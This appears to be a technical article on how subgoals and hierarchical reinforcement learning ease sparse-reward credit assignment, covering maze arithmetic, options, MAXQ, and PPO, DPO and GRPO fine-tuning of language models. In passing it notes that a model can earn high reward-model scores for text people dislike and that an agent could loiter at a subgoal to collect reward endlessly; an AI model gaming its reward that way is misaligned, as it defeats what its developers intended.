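# Subgoal decomposition in hierarchical reinforcement learning as a remedy for sparse rewards, and its transfer to fine-tuning language models

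## Rewards, subgoals and fine-tuning: the background

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number, called a reward, that scores the result, and shifts towards the behaviour that scored well. Many tasks give a reward only at the end, for example when a game is won, a maze is solved or a program passes its tests. A learner with no other feedback then has to work out which of its many earlier actions led to the reward. Hierarchical reinforcement learning methods split a long task into subtasks, which can provide feedback along the way. Since 2019 researchers have also used reinforcement learning to train language models, where the feedback again usually comes once, for the finished answer, and some of them have used subgoals there too.

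### States, actions and returns

The usual name for the learner is the agent, and whatever it acts on is the environment. At each decision $t$ the agent finds itself in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, and receives a reward $r_t$, which may be zero. Nobody tells it what the correct action would have been. As Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out, its actions also determine which data it sees next, so a bad habit can hide the evidence against itself. One attempt at the task from start to finish is an episode, and the number of decisions in it, $T$, is the horizon. The agent's rule for acting is its policy, these days usually a neural network, which gives the probability of each action in each state:

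$$\pi(a \mid s) = P(a_t = a \mid s_t = s).$$

The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards from the present decision to the end of the episode:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-1-t} r_{T-1}.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards; at $\gamma = 1$ all rewards count in full. Bista illustrates why the sum matters with a drone that relays a phone signal. Hovering over a crowd earns the most immediate reward, but if the battery is low, the drone earns more over the whole mission by leaving to recharge.

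An agent knows its return only after the fact, so most algorithms also work with expectations. The value of a state is the average return from there on if the agent keeps to its policy, and the action value is the same average given a particular next action:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s, a].$$

Their difference, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, is the advantage: how much better this action is than what the policy does on average in that state. The advantage drives the policy-gradient algorithms, the family that matters most for language models. They change the network's parameters $\theta$ in proportion to

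$$A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The gradient is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more probable. The parameters move in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

A terminal reward arrives only when the episode ends, and it is the most common form of sparse reward. Any earlier reward is an intermediate reward. If the only reward is a terminal reward $R$ and $\gamma = 1$, the return is $G_t = R$ at every step, so the first and last actions have the same return regardless of what each contributed. Determining which actions were responsible for the reward is the credit assignment problem.

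### A task with ten decisions

In an example maze, an agent passes ten junctions in a row and chooses one of four corridors at each. Only one of the $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible sequences of choices leads out. A wrong turn leads to another junction as usual, with no sign of the mistake. After the tenth choice, the agent receives a reward of 1 if all ten choices were right and 0 otherwise. The state is the list of choices so far.

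For an agent that chooses at random, the value of the starting state is therefore about one in a million. After nine correct choices, the value is 1/4. At the last junction, the correct corridor has an action value of 1 and so an advantage of 3/4, while each wrong corridor has an advantage of −1/4. The same calculation at the first junction gives the correct corridor an advantage of $4^{-9} - 4^{-10}$, or about three millionths. A wrong turn at either junction ruins the episode, but one at the last junction lowers the expected return about 260,000 times as much as one at the first. This is one way to see why learning from terminal rewards is slow.

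### Three parts of decomposition

Suppose a designer makes the position after five correct choices a subgoal, a partial result to reach on the way. This can change the learning problem in three separate ways.

With temporal abstraction, the agent makes decisions that cover several steps. If each decision covers a run of five corridors, the agent chooses twice instead of ten times. This alone doesn't shrink the search, because there are $4^5 = 1{,}024$ possible runs of five, and two choices from 1,024 still make 1,048,576 combinations. The search shrinks only if a designer or earlier learning has shortened the list of runs. Credit assignment changes even with the full list, since credit for the final reward is divided among two decisions rather than ten.

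The designer can instead add an intermediate reward at the halfway position and change nothing else. The policy is still flat, meaning it has one level and picks one corridor at a time, but a random walker now receives some reward in about one episode out of 1,024.

There may instead be two policies, a higher one that picks a place to aim for and a lower one that picks corridors to get there. Designers often give the lower policy a pseudo-reward for arriving, separate from the task's own reward, but both policies can learn from the terminal reward alone.

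A method can use any one of these parts without the other two, and recent work on language models combines them in different ways. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the classical arrangement, in which a higher controller learns what to select and a lower one learns to carry it out. *HiPER* (2026), a method for training language models that act as agents, keeps temporal abstraction but replaces the fixed menu of sub-policies with subgoals that the model writes in free text. A follow-up, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026), uses the same set-up and defines a subgoal as a written intermediate objective that normally takes several tool calls to complete. A joint policy with a single set of trainable parameters covers its whole hierarchy. All three works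 belong to hierarchical reinforcement learning, but a result for one may not apply to the others.

The distinction affects which benefits to expect. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists exploration, credit assignment and transfer as the main benefits of hierarchy for learning. Its running example is a researcher whose experiment has failed. She is better off asking whether she chose the right evaluation metric than reviewing every keystroke, which is an argument for decisions that span many steps. Subgoals that are easier to reach than the final goal help exploration. Transfer means reusing a skill from one task in the next, so it requires a skill that can be separated from the original task, and a bonus at the halfway mark does not provide one.

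Hierarchy also doesn't raise the best performance an agent can reach. Klissarov and colleagues note that basic actions alone can always express the best policy, and a fixed set of larger moves may rule that policy out. For example, a ready-made skill for opening doors fails on a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle. Hierarchy typically lets an agent learn a decent policy from less experience, but dividing the task badly can remove even that benefit.

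### How developers fine-tune a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the network. Training on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues text fluently but doesn't reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard method for turning a base model into an assistant, a method OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022.

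Fine-tuning begins with supervised training, in which developers train the model to predict good answers to prompts, token by token. Early recipes used on the order of 10,000 prompts with answers.

Next comes the reward model. People compare two answers to the same prompt $x$ and mark one as better; call it $y_c$, for chosen, and the other $y_r$, for rejected. A second network, usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, learns to give each answer a score $R_\phi(x,y)$. The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers one answer depends only on the gap between the two scores:

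$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(R_\phi(x,y_c) - R_\phi(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. When the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. When the chosen answer's score is higher by 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. Adding the same constant to all the scores doesn't change the loss, so a score has meaning only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

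In the last stage the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the scores. The objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[R_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The second term penalizes the model for moving its probabilities away from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the size of this penalty. Without a penalty like this, the model can get high scores for text that no human judge would like, because the reward model only approximates human preferences.

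The algorithm that made this recipe famous is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It adds a value network, which forecasts the return from each token onwards, and it limits the size of each update. With $\rho_t$ for the ratio between an action's probability now and its probability when the model generated the data, PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t, \; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big).$$

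Once a token with a positive advantage is more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as probable as when it was sampled, the expression becomes constant and its gradient is zero, so it stops raising the token's probability. It likewise stops lowering the probability of a token with a negative advantage once that probability falls below $1-\varepsilon$ times its value at sampling.

Where in the answer does the reward arrive? Written out token by token, for an answer of $T$ tokens, it is

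$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \;+\; \begin{cases} R_\phi(x,y) & \text{at the last token} \\ 0 & \text{before it.} \end{cases}$$

The drift penalty is, strictly speaking, an intermediate reward, since it applies at every token, but it carries no information about whether the answer is any good. That information comes only at the end, as in the maze. In Lambert's example, the reward model scores a finished answer 0.73. Leaving the drift penalty aside, the return from every token is 0.73. The value network's forecasts rise from 0.45 to 0.73 over the answer, so the advantage falls from 0.28 to zero. Any distinction PPO draws between tokens in this case comes from the forecasts rather than the reward.

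Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. The policy that maximises the penalised objective has a known form: $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(R(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when one subtracts the scores of two answers. Putting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula yields a loss on the language model itself:

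$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

Training then needs only a dataset of compared answers, and in its standard form the model generates nothing while it learns. DPO is popular because it takes little compute, though it performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning in the comparisons that Lambert reviews. The feedback is again a single judgment on finished answers.

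For mathematics and code a program can often check the result, by matching the final number or running unit tests, and the reward is simply 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Developers commonly pair such rewards with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does away with the value network. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same problem, and each answer's advantage is its reward measured against the group:

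$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a good step or a bad one. If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Many developers therefore first filter for problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time.

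### From the maze to the written answer

Subgoals that help an agent in a maze may be worth trying with a model that writes an answer, because the pattern of reward is much the same. But the maze agent starts from random choices, whereas fine-tuning starts from a model that already writes sensible text and may get many of the early steps right without help. In ordinary preference training, the environment also does nothing between tokens, and practitioners often treat the whole answer as a single action, so there is no obvious intermediate state to use as a subgoal. A model that works through a long task with tools is much more like the maze agent, because each tool call returns something new.

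## Why a reward that comes only at the end slows learning

In the ten-junction maze, the correct first turn has an advantage of about three millionths. That small advantage reflects several difficulties, and subgoals relieve some of them much more than others. First, the agent has to find the reward. The reward's value then has to spread from the last action back to the first. Finally, because a terminal reward is one score for the whole episode, the agent has to average over many episodes to tell which actions mattered.

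### Finding the reward

An agent that picks corridors at random needs 1,048,576 attempts on average to succeed once, and until then it has nothing to learn from. After that many attempts, it still has a 37 per cent chance of not having succeeded. An agent that never repeats a failed sequence still needs about 524,000 attempts on average, because each failure rules out only one sequence.

Now suppose the agent can recognise the position after five correct choices. It finds that position in about $4^5 = 1{,}024$ attempts, keeps the five choices that led there, and needs about 1,024 more attempts for the second half. The total is about 2,048 attempts, 512 times fewer than the $4^5 \times 4^5$ needed without the subgoal, because the attempts for the two halves are added instead of multiplied.

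This arithmetic assumes that the halfway position gives off some signal, which in practice means an intermediate reward, and that the agent repeats the first five choices without error while it searches for the rest. If it gets each of them right only 90 per cent of the time, it reaches the halfway point in 59 per cent of attempts, and the second half takes about 1,730 attempts instead of 1,024. The position of the subgoal matters more. A subgoal after three choices leaves a search of $4^3 + 4^7 = 16{,}448$ attempts, and one after nine choices leaves 262,148. The subgoal also has to lie on the way out, because a reward for reaching a dead end would make the agent search for it without bringing it any closer to the exit. A flat policy with a good memory and one well-placed reward gets the full reduction in attempts, without a second policy or decisions that cover several steps.

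### Carrying the value back

Once the agent has found the reward, the earlier states still have to acquire their values. The cleanest way to see this cost is to remove the search altogether and give the agent a complete map. Value iteration is the standard algorithm for that case. It starts with a value of zero everywhere and then sweeps over all the states again and again, recomputing each value from those of the neighbouring states:

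$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V_k(s') \,\big],$$

where $s'$ is the state to which action $a$ leads. With a single reward $B$ at the goal, the first sweep gives a positive value only to the states one step away. The second sweep extends this to states two steps away, and so on. If $d$ is the distance from state $s$ to the goal, then after $k$ sweeps

$$V_k(s) = \begin{cases} \gamma^{d-1} B & \text{if } d \le k, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

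Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021) used this formula in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* to calculate how many sweeps subgoals save. Their example is a walled four-by-four grid with the goal eight steps from the start. With a reward only at the goal, the start has no positive value until the eighth sweep. When two cells on the way also give a reward, three sweeps are enough, because the next reward is never more than three steps away.

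They proved both counts in general. Write $D(s,s')$ for the smallest number of steps from $s$ to $s'$, $s_0$ for the start, $g$ for the goal and $i_1, \dots, i_N$ for the subgoals in order. With a terminal reward, an agent that always moves to the best-looking next state reaches the goal after $k \ge D(s_0, g)$ sweeps. With rewarded subgoals, it does so after

$$k \ge \max\{D(s_0,i_1),\, D(i_1,i_2),\, \dots,\, D(i_N,g)\}.$$

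In both cases the agent takes the shortest path. The second result requires a deterministic environment, subgoals that every route passes in the same order, equal rewards for all subgoals, and no way to visit a subgoal twice in one episode. Without the last condition, the agent could stay near a high-reward subgoal and collect its reward forever.

For the ten-junction maze, the propositions imply that propagation takes ten sweeps without the halfway reward and five with it. The subgoal therefore cuts propagation by a factor of two, compared with 512 for the search. The gain is much smaller because propagation goes from a sum of distances to their maximum, while the search goes from a product to a sum.

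An agent without a map faces both problems at once. Q-learning keeps an estimate of the value of each action. In its simplest form, it updates only the action just taken, using the estimate for the state that followed. In the maze, the agent therefore learns only about the tenth junction from its first success. The value reaches the ninth junction the next time the agent makes nine correct choices, then the eighth after eight correct choices, and so on. If the agent chooses at random until it reaches a state with a positive value, learning the whole route takes $4^{10} + 4^9 + \dots + 4 = 1{,}398{,}100$ attempts on average, three quarters of which go to finding the first success.

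Zhai and colleagues also trained Q-learners on small grid worlds, where both savings matter. In a maze with a single path, they compared a reward of 10 at the goal with the same reward plus 1 for each of several marked squares. After 36 episodes, all 100 independently trained agents with the extra rewards reached the goal, compared with 10 of the 100 without them. In a world of locked doors and keys, all the agents that also earned rewards for keys and doors reached the goal after 80 episodes, compared with only 10 of the others. In a different grid with several routes, where the goal gave a reward of 10 and each key or door gave 2, the agents settled on a 24-step path with more doors to open, although a 12-step path existed. With a goal reward of 1,000, they came close to the short path. Badly chosen extra rewards can do more harm than lengthening the route. In a Pacman game, Zhai and colleagues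 found that a reward for merely surviving led to very few wins.

### One score for every action

The delay in propagation comes from bootstrapping, which means updating each estimate from the next one. An algorithm can avoid this delay by applying the final score directly to every action in the episode. REINFORCE, the oldest policy-gradient algorithm, does this, and the algorithms for language models descend from it. Its formula takes a few lines to derive and shows the drawback of this approach.

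Let $\tau$ stand for a complete episode, $R(\tau)$ for its terminal reward and $P_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability that the policy with parameters $\theta$ produces it. The expected reward is $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau) R(\tau)$. Since $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The probability of an episode is a product of the agent's choices and the environment's responses. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they don't depend on $\theta$. What is left gives an estimate from a single episode:

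$$\hat g = R(\tau) \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} g_t, \qquad g_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The gradient estimate is correct on average, but the same number $R$ multiplies every term, including the terms for actions that had no effect on the outcome. The term for such an action averages to zero over many episodes, because $\sum_a \pi\,\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \sum_a \pi = \nabla 1 = 0$. In any one episode, however, it isn't zero and moves the parameters in a random direction, and each extra step in the episode adds another random movement.

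For two different steps, the average of $g_t \cdot g_u$ is zero, by the same argument applied to the later step, so the average squared length of the sum is the sum of the average squared lengths. If each of these is at most $C$ and the reward lies between 0 and 1, the variance of $\hat g$ is at most $CT$, a bound that grows in proportion to the horizon. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) states this result and divides the variance by the squared length of the true gradient to get the noise scale, $\nu$. If the true gradient doesn't shrink as episodes get longer, the noise scale also grows at most linearly, and a batch needs proportionally more episodes to keep the same accuracy. When an agent instead adds up rewards from every step, the total can also grow with $T$, and the standard bound on the variance rises to the order of $T^3$.

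The maze is a poor illustration here, because the only episode with a reward is one in which every choice was right. A better one is a task with $T$ four-way decisions in which only the first matters, and the reward of 1 for getting it right comes at the end. Take a policy that chooses at random and has separate parameters for each decision. The squared length of the true gradient is 3/64 whatever the horizon, while the average squared length of a one-episode estimate is $3T/16$. The noise scale comes to exactly

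$$\nu = \frac{3T/16}{3/64} - 1 = 4T - 1,$$

which is 3 for one decision, 39 for ten and 399 for a hundred. Wei and colleagues approximate how well an unbiased estimate from $B$ episodes lines up with the true gradient by $1/\sqrt{1+\nu/B}$, where 1 means perfect alignment. For a single episode with ten decisions this is 0.16, and with a hundred decisions it is 0.05.

Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, lowers the noise in the estimate without changing its mean. In the example, $\nu$ falls from $4T-1$ to $3T-1$, so it still grows with $T$. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) gives a general formula for the variance at one decision, which is the average squared length of $g_t$ times the variance of the return after subtracting the baseline. The derivation assumes that $g_t$ and the return are unrelated. This is true of actions that don't affect the return, and for them the product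 of $g_t$ and the return is all noise. If it were true of every action, the gradient would be zero.

A reward given right after the first decision reduces noise much more than a baseline does. An algorithm can then credit each reward only to the actions before it, so later decisions don't enter the estimate and the noise scale is 3 at any horizon. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) gives a more general result for discounted rewards. The variance bound for an estimator that follows this rule stays finite as the horizon grows, while the bound for REINFORCE doesn't. When the only reward comes at the end, the rule changes nothing because every action comes before the reward.

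Upper bounds like these limit how fast the noise can grow but do not show how fast it actually grows. The bound in *Ranking Policy Gradient* (2019), for instance, grows with the square of the horizon. *Analyzing the Variance of Policy Gradient Estimators for the Linear-Quadratic Regulator* (2019) studies a standard control problem and gives upper and lower bounds that agree in all but two quantities, one of which is the horizon.

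Wei and colleagues measured this more directly. They trained agents on two simulated control tasks, added up the environment's rewards over each episode and gave the agent the total only at the end. They then compared PPO, which has a value network, with GRPO, which does not. On a pendulum task with 5 steps, GRPO beat a heavily bootstrapped PPO even at the smallest batch size, 4 episodes per update. It needed 256 episodes per update to get ahead with 25 steps, and 65,536 with 200 steps. On a harder 200-step task with a simulated running robot, a lightly bootstrapped PPO was still ahead at 65,536 episodes per update. In these tasks, the noise scale rose with the horizon, while the true gradient did not shrink.

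Bigger batches and a good value network can therefore compensate for the noise. However, errors in the value network's forecasts bias the gradient, and more episodes don't remove that bias. The results for language models followed the same pattern. GRPO matched the lightly bootstrapped PPO at 256 answers per update on short mathematics problems and at 2,048 attempts per update for agents that work in a computer terminal. The two experiments used different models, though, and the tasks differed in more than length.

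### When the search is the agent's own fault

The million attempts in the maze assumed that the agent chose its actions at random. Researchers in the early 1990s had concluded that Q-learning without prior knowledge could need exponentially many steps to reach a goal, even in small deterministic environments. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, attributed this to how researchers set up the task. If the goal pays a positive reward and all the estimates start at zero, they stay at zero until the first success, so every action looks equally good and the agent wanders at random.

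One remedy is to give the agent a reward of -1 for every action and start all its estimates at zero. The estimate for each action it tries then drops below zero, so it turns next to actions it hasn't tried. The other remedy is to keep the goal reward and start with high estimates, which works for the same reason, because untried actions look better than they are. With the penalty, the number of steps the agent takes to reach the goal grows at most with the cube of the number of states. The penalty is strictly an intermediate reward, since it arrives at every step, but it gives no information about where the goal is.

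In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons describe a layout in which the states form a row. Each state has one action that leads forward and one that leads back to each earlier state. Any algorithm that starts without knowing the layout can need at least $(n^3-n)/6$ steps to get through $n$ states. For ten states, that is 165 steps, while a random walker needs about 703,000 on average.

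Policy gradients can fail on a similar task, even without noise. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal et al., 2019) analyses a chain of $T+2$ states with four actions in each, of which only one leads towards a reward at the far end. If the policy gives that action a probability below 1/4 in every state, then on a long enough chain the gradient's norm is at most $(1/3)^{T/4}$. For $T = 600$ this is less than $10^{-71}$, while the policy's value is at least 75 below the best possible. This bound holds for the exact gradient, which an agent could compute only with perfect knowledge of the task. Many of the higher derivatives are just as small, so methods that use curvature don't help either. An algorithm that stops when the gradient is close to zero would stop here and return a very poor policy.

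The same paper proves that gradient ascent finds a near-optimal policy if training begins from a spread of states that covers the ones a good policy visits. The number of updates in the guarantee grows with the square of a ratio that measures how badly the starting states cover those a good policy visits. On the chain, this ratio is infinite because every episode starts at the near end. An agent that keeps its solution to the first half of a maze improves its coverage, since its later searches in effect begin from the halfway point.

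Agarwal and colleagues point out that the chain isn't hard for every algorithm. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) had already presented E3 ("explicit explore or exploit"), which builds a model from its experience and uses it to decide whether to collect reward or head for states it knows too little about. The number of actions E3 needs for near-optimal behaviour is polynomial in the number of states and the effective horizon. R-max, by Brafman and Tennenholtz, gets a similar guarantee by planning as if every insufficiently tried action led to the highest possible reward. Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) methods add a bonus to each action's estimated value and reduce it as the action is tried more often. Policy gradients can use a bonus too. *MADE* (2021) added one to the objective for visiting neglected regions, and the policy quickly reached the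 optimum on the chain from the 2019 analysis.

Undirected exploration fails when rewards are sparse, but in a small world a better explorer can succeed without subgoals. Even with such guarantees, training can take very long. Lim and DeJong (2005), in *Towards Finite-Sample Convergence of Direct Reinforcement Learning*, ran E3 on a chain with at most ten states, and it needed many orders of magnitude more steps than a Q-learner that explored at random. They also point out that Koenig and Simmons's result covers only deterministic worlds, but high initial estimates still did well in a second, partly random task with a reward of 10 at one end and an easier reward of 1 at the other. Q-learners with low initial estimates quickly learned to go for the 1, while those with high estimates learned to reach the 10 exponentially faster.

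"Small" refers to the number of states, and the ten-junction maze, unlike the chain, has about 1.4 million of them, one for each possible list of choices so far. A bound that is polynomial in the number of states therefore guarantees very little. No search order can beat the average of 524,000 attempts, because a failed attempt reveals nothing about the other sequences. A reward at the halfway point helps because it supplies information that no exploration method could derive without it.

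### Where the rewards lie

Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) argue in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* that the rarity of rewards is the wrong measure of a task's difficulty. They define reward density as the share of all possible moves that earn more than the usual reward. In their first example, a small grid has 101 possible moves, of which three lead to the exit and are rewarded, so the density is 3/101, or 0.0297. They then disabled up to four unrewarded moves, one after another. This raised the density to at most 3/97, or 0.0309, but an agent that explored at random for 200,000 steps found the exit less often. The changes in density are tiny and the moves were hand-picked, so the example shows only that a task can become harder even as its reward density rises.

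The rest of the paper concerns bottlenecks. A bottleneck is a smallest set of moves whose removal would cut every route from the start to the goal, such as the moves through the only door between two rooms. The agent must make one of these moves to reach the goal, and the bottleneck has zero-incentive dynamics if none of them earns more reward than usual.

Molinghen and Lenaerts tested such bottlenecks in the Laser Learning Environment, where a team of agents has to reach the exits of a grid crossed by coloured lasers. An agent can stand in a beam of its own colour to block it for the others, but dies in a beam of any other colour. Collecting a gem or reaching an exit adds 1 to the reward, a death subtracts 1 and ends the episode, and crossing a laser adds nothing. On a map with four agents and three lasers, they trained five algorithms for 4 million steps each. Three of them, VDN, QMIX and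 QPLEX, are general methods for teams and don't use subgoals. MASER picks subgoals from past experience by their expected return and rewards the agents for moving towards them. HAVEN uses a separate higher-level policy to set subgoals for the agents every three steps.

Neither MASER nor HAVEN did better than VDN, which earlier work had shown could not complete the map. With an added reward for crossing lasers, all five algorithms learned to bring the whole team to the exits. HAVEN has two of the three parts of decomposition, separate policies and decisions that cover several steps, but it still failed until the environment rewarded the subtask. VDN has neither part and succeeded with the added reward alone. The paper suggests that MASER and HAVEN may be able to recognise a subgoal only if some reward already points to it, which would fit the way MASER chooses subgoals. It also claims that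 no existing method overcomes the problem, but the experiment doesn't support so broad a claim. None of the five algorithms gives a bonus for new states, so the experiment didn't test directed exploration, which works on the chain.

A further experiment kept the number of rewards fixed and varied their timing. On a smaller map with two lasers, the team received a reward the first time each agent crossed each laser, either immediately or after a delay of one to four steps. The rewards were designed to leave the best policy unchanged. Over 30 training runs for each delay, VDN learned better policies when the reward came sooner after the crossing. This is probably because VDN learned through one-step updates, as in Q-learning. With a delay of four steps, the value of a crossing has to pass back through four more states before it reaches the move that earned the reward.

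## How a task is split: options, subroutines and goal-setting managers

One-step updates like VDN's carry value back one action at a time, but when a single decision covers several actions, one update carries value back over all of them. Hierarchical methods build on this and differ mainly in where the lower-level behaviour comes from. A programmer can write that behaviour in full or specify only its goal, or a second policy can choose the goal during training.

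### Options

In 1999 Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced the option, a general form for decisions that can last more than one step. An option consists of a set of states where it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a stopping rule $\beta(s)$, which gives the probability that it ends on reaching state $s$. An option for walking down a corridor could start anywhere in the corridor, always step forward, and stop with probability 1 at the next junction. A basic action is an option that always stops after one step.

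Suppose option $o$ starts in state $s$, runs for $N$ steps and ends in state $s'$. The agent adds up the discounted rewards on the way,

$$R = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{N-1} r_{t+N-1},$$

and treats the whole run as one decision. A task whose decisions can take different numbers of steps is a semi-Markov decision process. Its Bellman equation, which expresses the value of one choice through the value of the next, is

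$$Q(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, R + \gamma^N \max_{o'} Q(s',o') \,\big].$$

Compared with the one-step version, $R$ replaces a single reward and the discount has the exponent $N$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, whatever follows a five-step option counts for $0.9^5 = 0.59$ of its value, exactly as it would after five separate actions. Q-learning changes in the same way. When an option ends, the agent moves its estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the new evidence:

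$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,o) + \alpha\big[R + \gamma^N \max_{o'} Q(s',o')\big].$$

In the ten-junction maze, suppose each option covers five corridors. The first success gives value to the correct option at the halfway position, and the next time the agent reaches that position, the value passes back to the start. This takes two updates, compared with ten for single actions. However, if the agent has an option for every possible five-corridor run, the search for the first success is no shorter than with single actions.

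In the simplest form, a programmer supplies each option's policy and the agent learns only which option to choose. Each decision can then last many steps and each option has its own policy, but the method adds no intermediate reward. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) reviews guarantees that an agent with a fixed list of options learns the best behaviour the list allows. If the list also includes the basic actions, the agent learns the best policy overall, but it is hard to prove that the options speed up learning, and they may slow it down. Later methods learn the options as well. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes option-critic as training the upper policy, the options' policies and their stopping rules together on the task's own reward.

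### MAXQ and the taxi

Writing a complete policy for every option is a lot of work. In MAXQ, Dietterich's method, the programmer instead specifies the states in which each subtask ends, the basic actions and other subtasks it may call, and a pseudo-reward for each way of ending. The agent then learns the subtask's policy, which is like filling in the body of a subroutine whose name and return conditions are already written.

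Dietterich's example is a taxi on a five-by-five grid with four landmarks. A passenger waits at one landmark and wants to go to another, or sometimes to the same one. The taxi can move in four directions, pick up the passenger and put the passenger down. The reward is −1 for each action, −10 for an illegal pickup or putdown, and +20 for a delivery. With 25 squares, five passenger locations (the four landmarks and the taxi) and four destinations, there are 500 states. The top-level task, Root, can call Get or Put. Get can call Navigate and the pickup action, and Put can call Navigate and the putdown action. Navigate takes a landmark as its argument and can call the four moves.

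MAXQ splits the value of each choice in two. If subtask $i$ calls subtask $a$ in state $s$, then

$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a).$$

$V(a,s)$ is the expected reward while $a$ runs. The completion value $C(i,s,a)$ is the expected reward from the end of $a$ to the end of $i$, discounted back to the start of $a$. $V(a,s)$ splits again into the value of whatever $a$ calls plus a completion value, so the value of the whole task is a sum with one term for each level.

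Suppose the passenger waits at the red landmark, one square north of the taxi, and wants to go to the blue one. The best policy takes one move, a pickup, seven moves and a putdown, so it costs 10 and earns 20. MAXQ arrives at the same value, 10, as follows:

$$\underbrace{V(\text{North})}_{-1} + \underbrace{C(\text{Navigate}, \text{North})}_{0} + \underbrace{C(\text{Get}, \text{Navigate})}_{-1} + \underbrace{C(\text{Root}, \text{Get})}_{12} = 10.$$

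Moving north gives a reward of −1 and completes Navigate, which adds no further reward. Finishing Get then takes only the pickup, for another −1. After that, finishing Root takes eight more actions at −1 each and brings a reward of 20, for a net 12.

To learn these numbers, the agent runs a subtask until it ends, counts its $N$ steps, and updates the caller's completion value:

$$C(i,s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,C(i,s,a) + \alpha\,\gamma^N \max_{a'}\big[V(a',s') + C(i,s',a')\big].$$

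For a basic action, Dietterich's algorithm averages the rewards received. Dietterich also applies the update to every state the subtask passed through, because a subtask that was the best choice at its start should still be the best choice halfway through.

Pseudo-rewards would distort the caller's estimates, so the full algorithm, MAXQ-Q, keeps two versions of each completion value. The subtask uses the version with the pseudo-reward only to choose its own actions, and its callers use the version without it. MAXQ thus has all three parts of decomposition: long decisions, separate policies and an extra reward for finishing a subtask.

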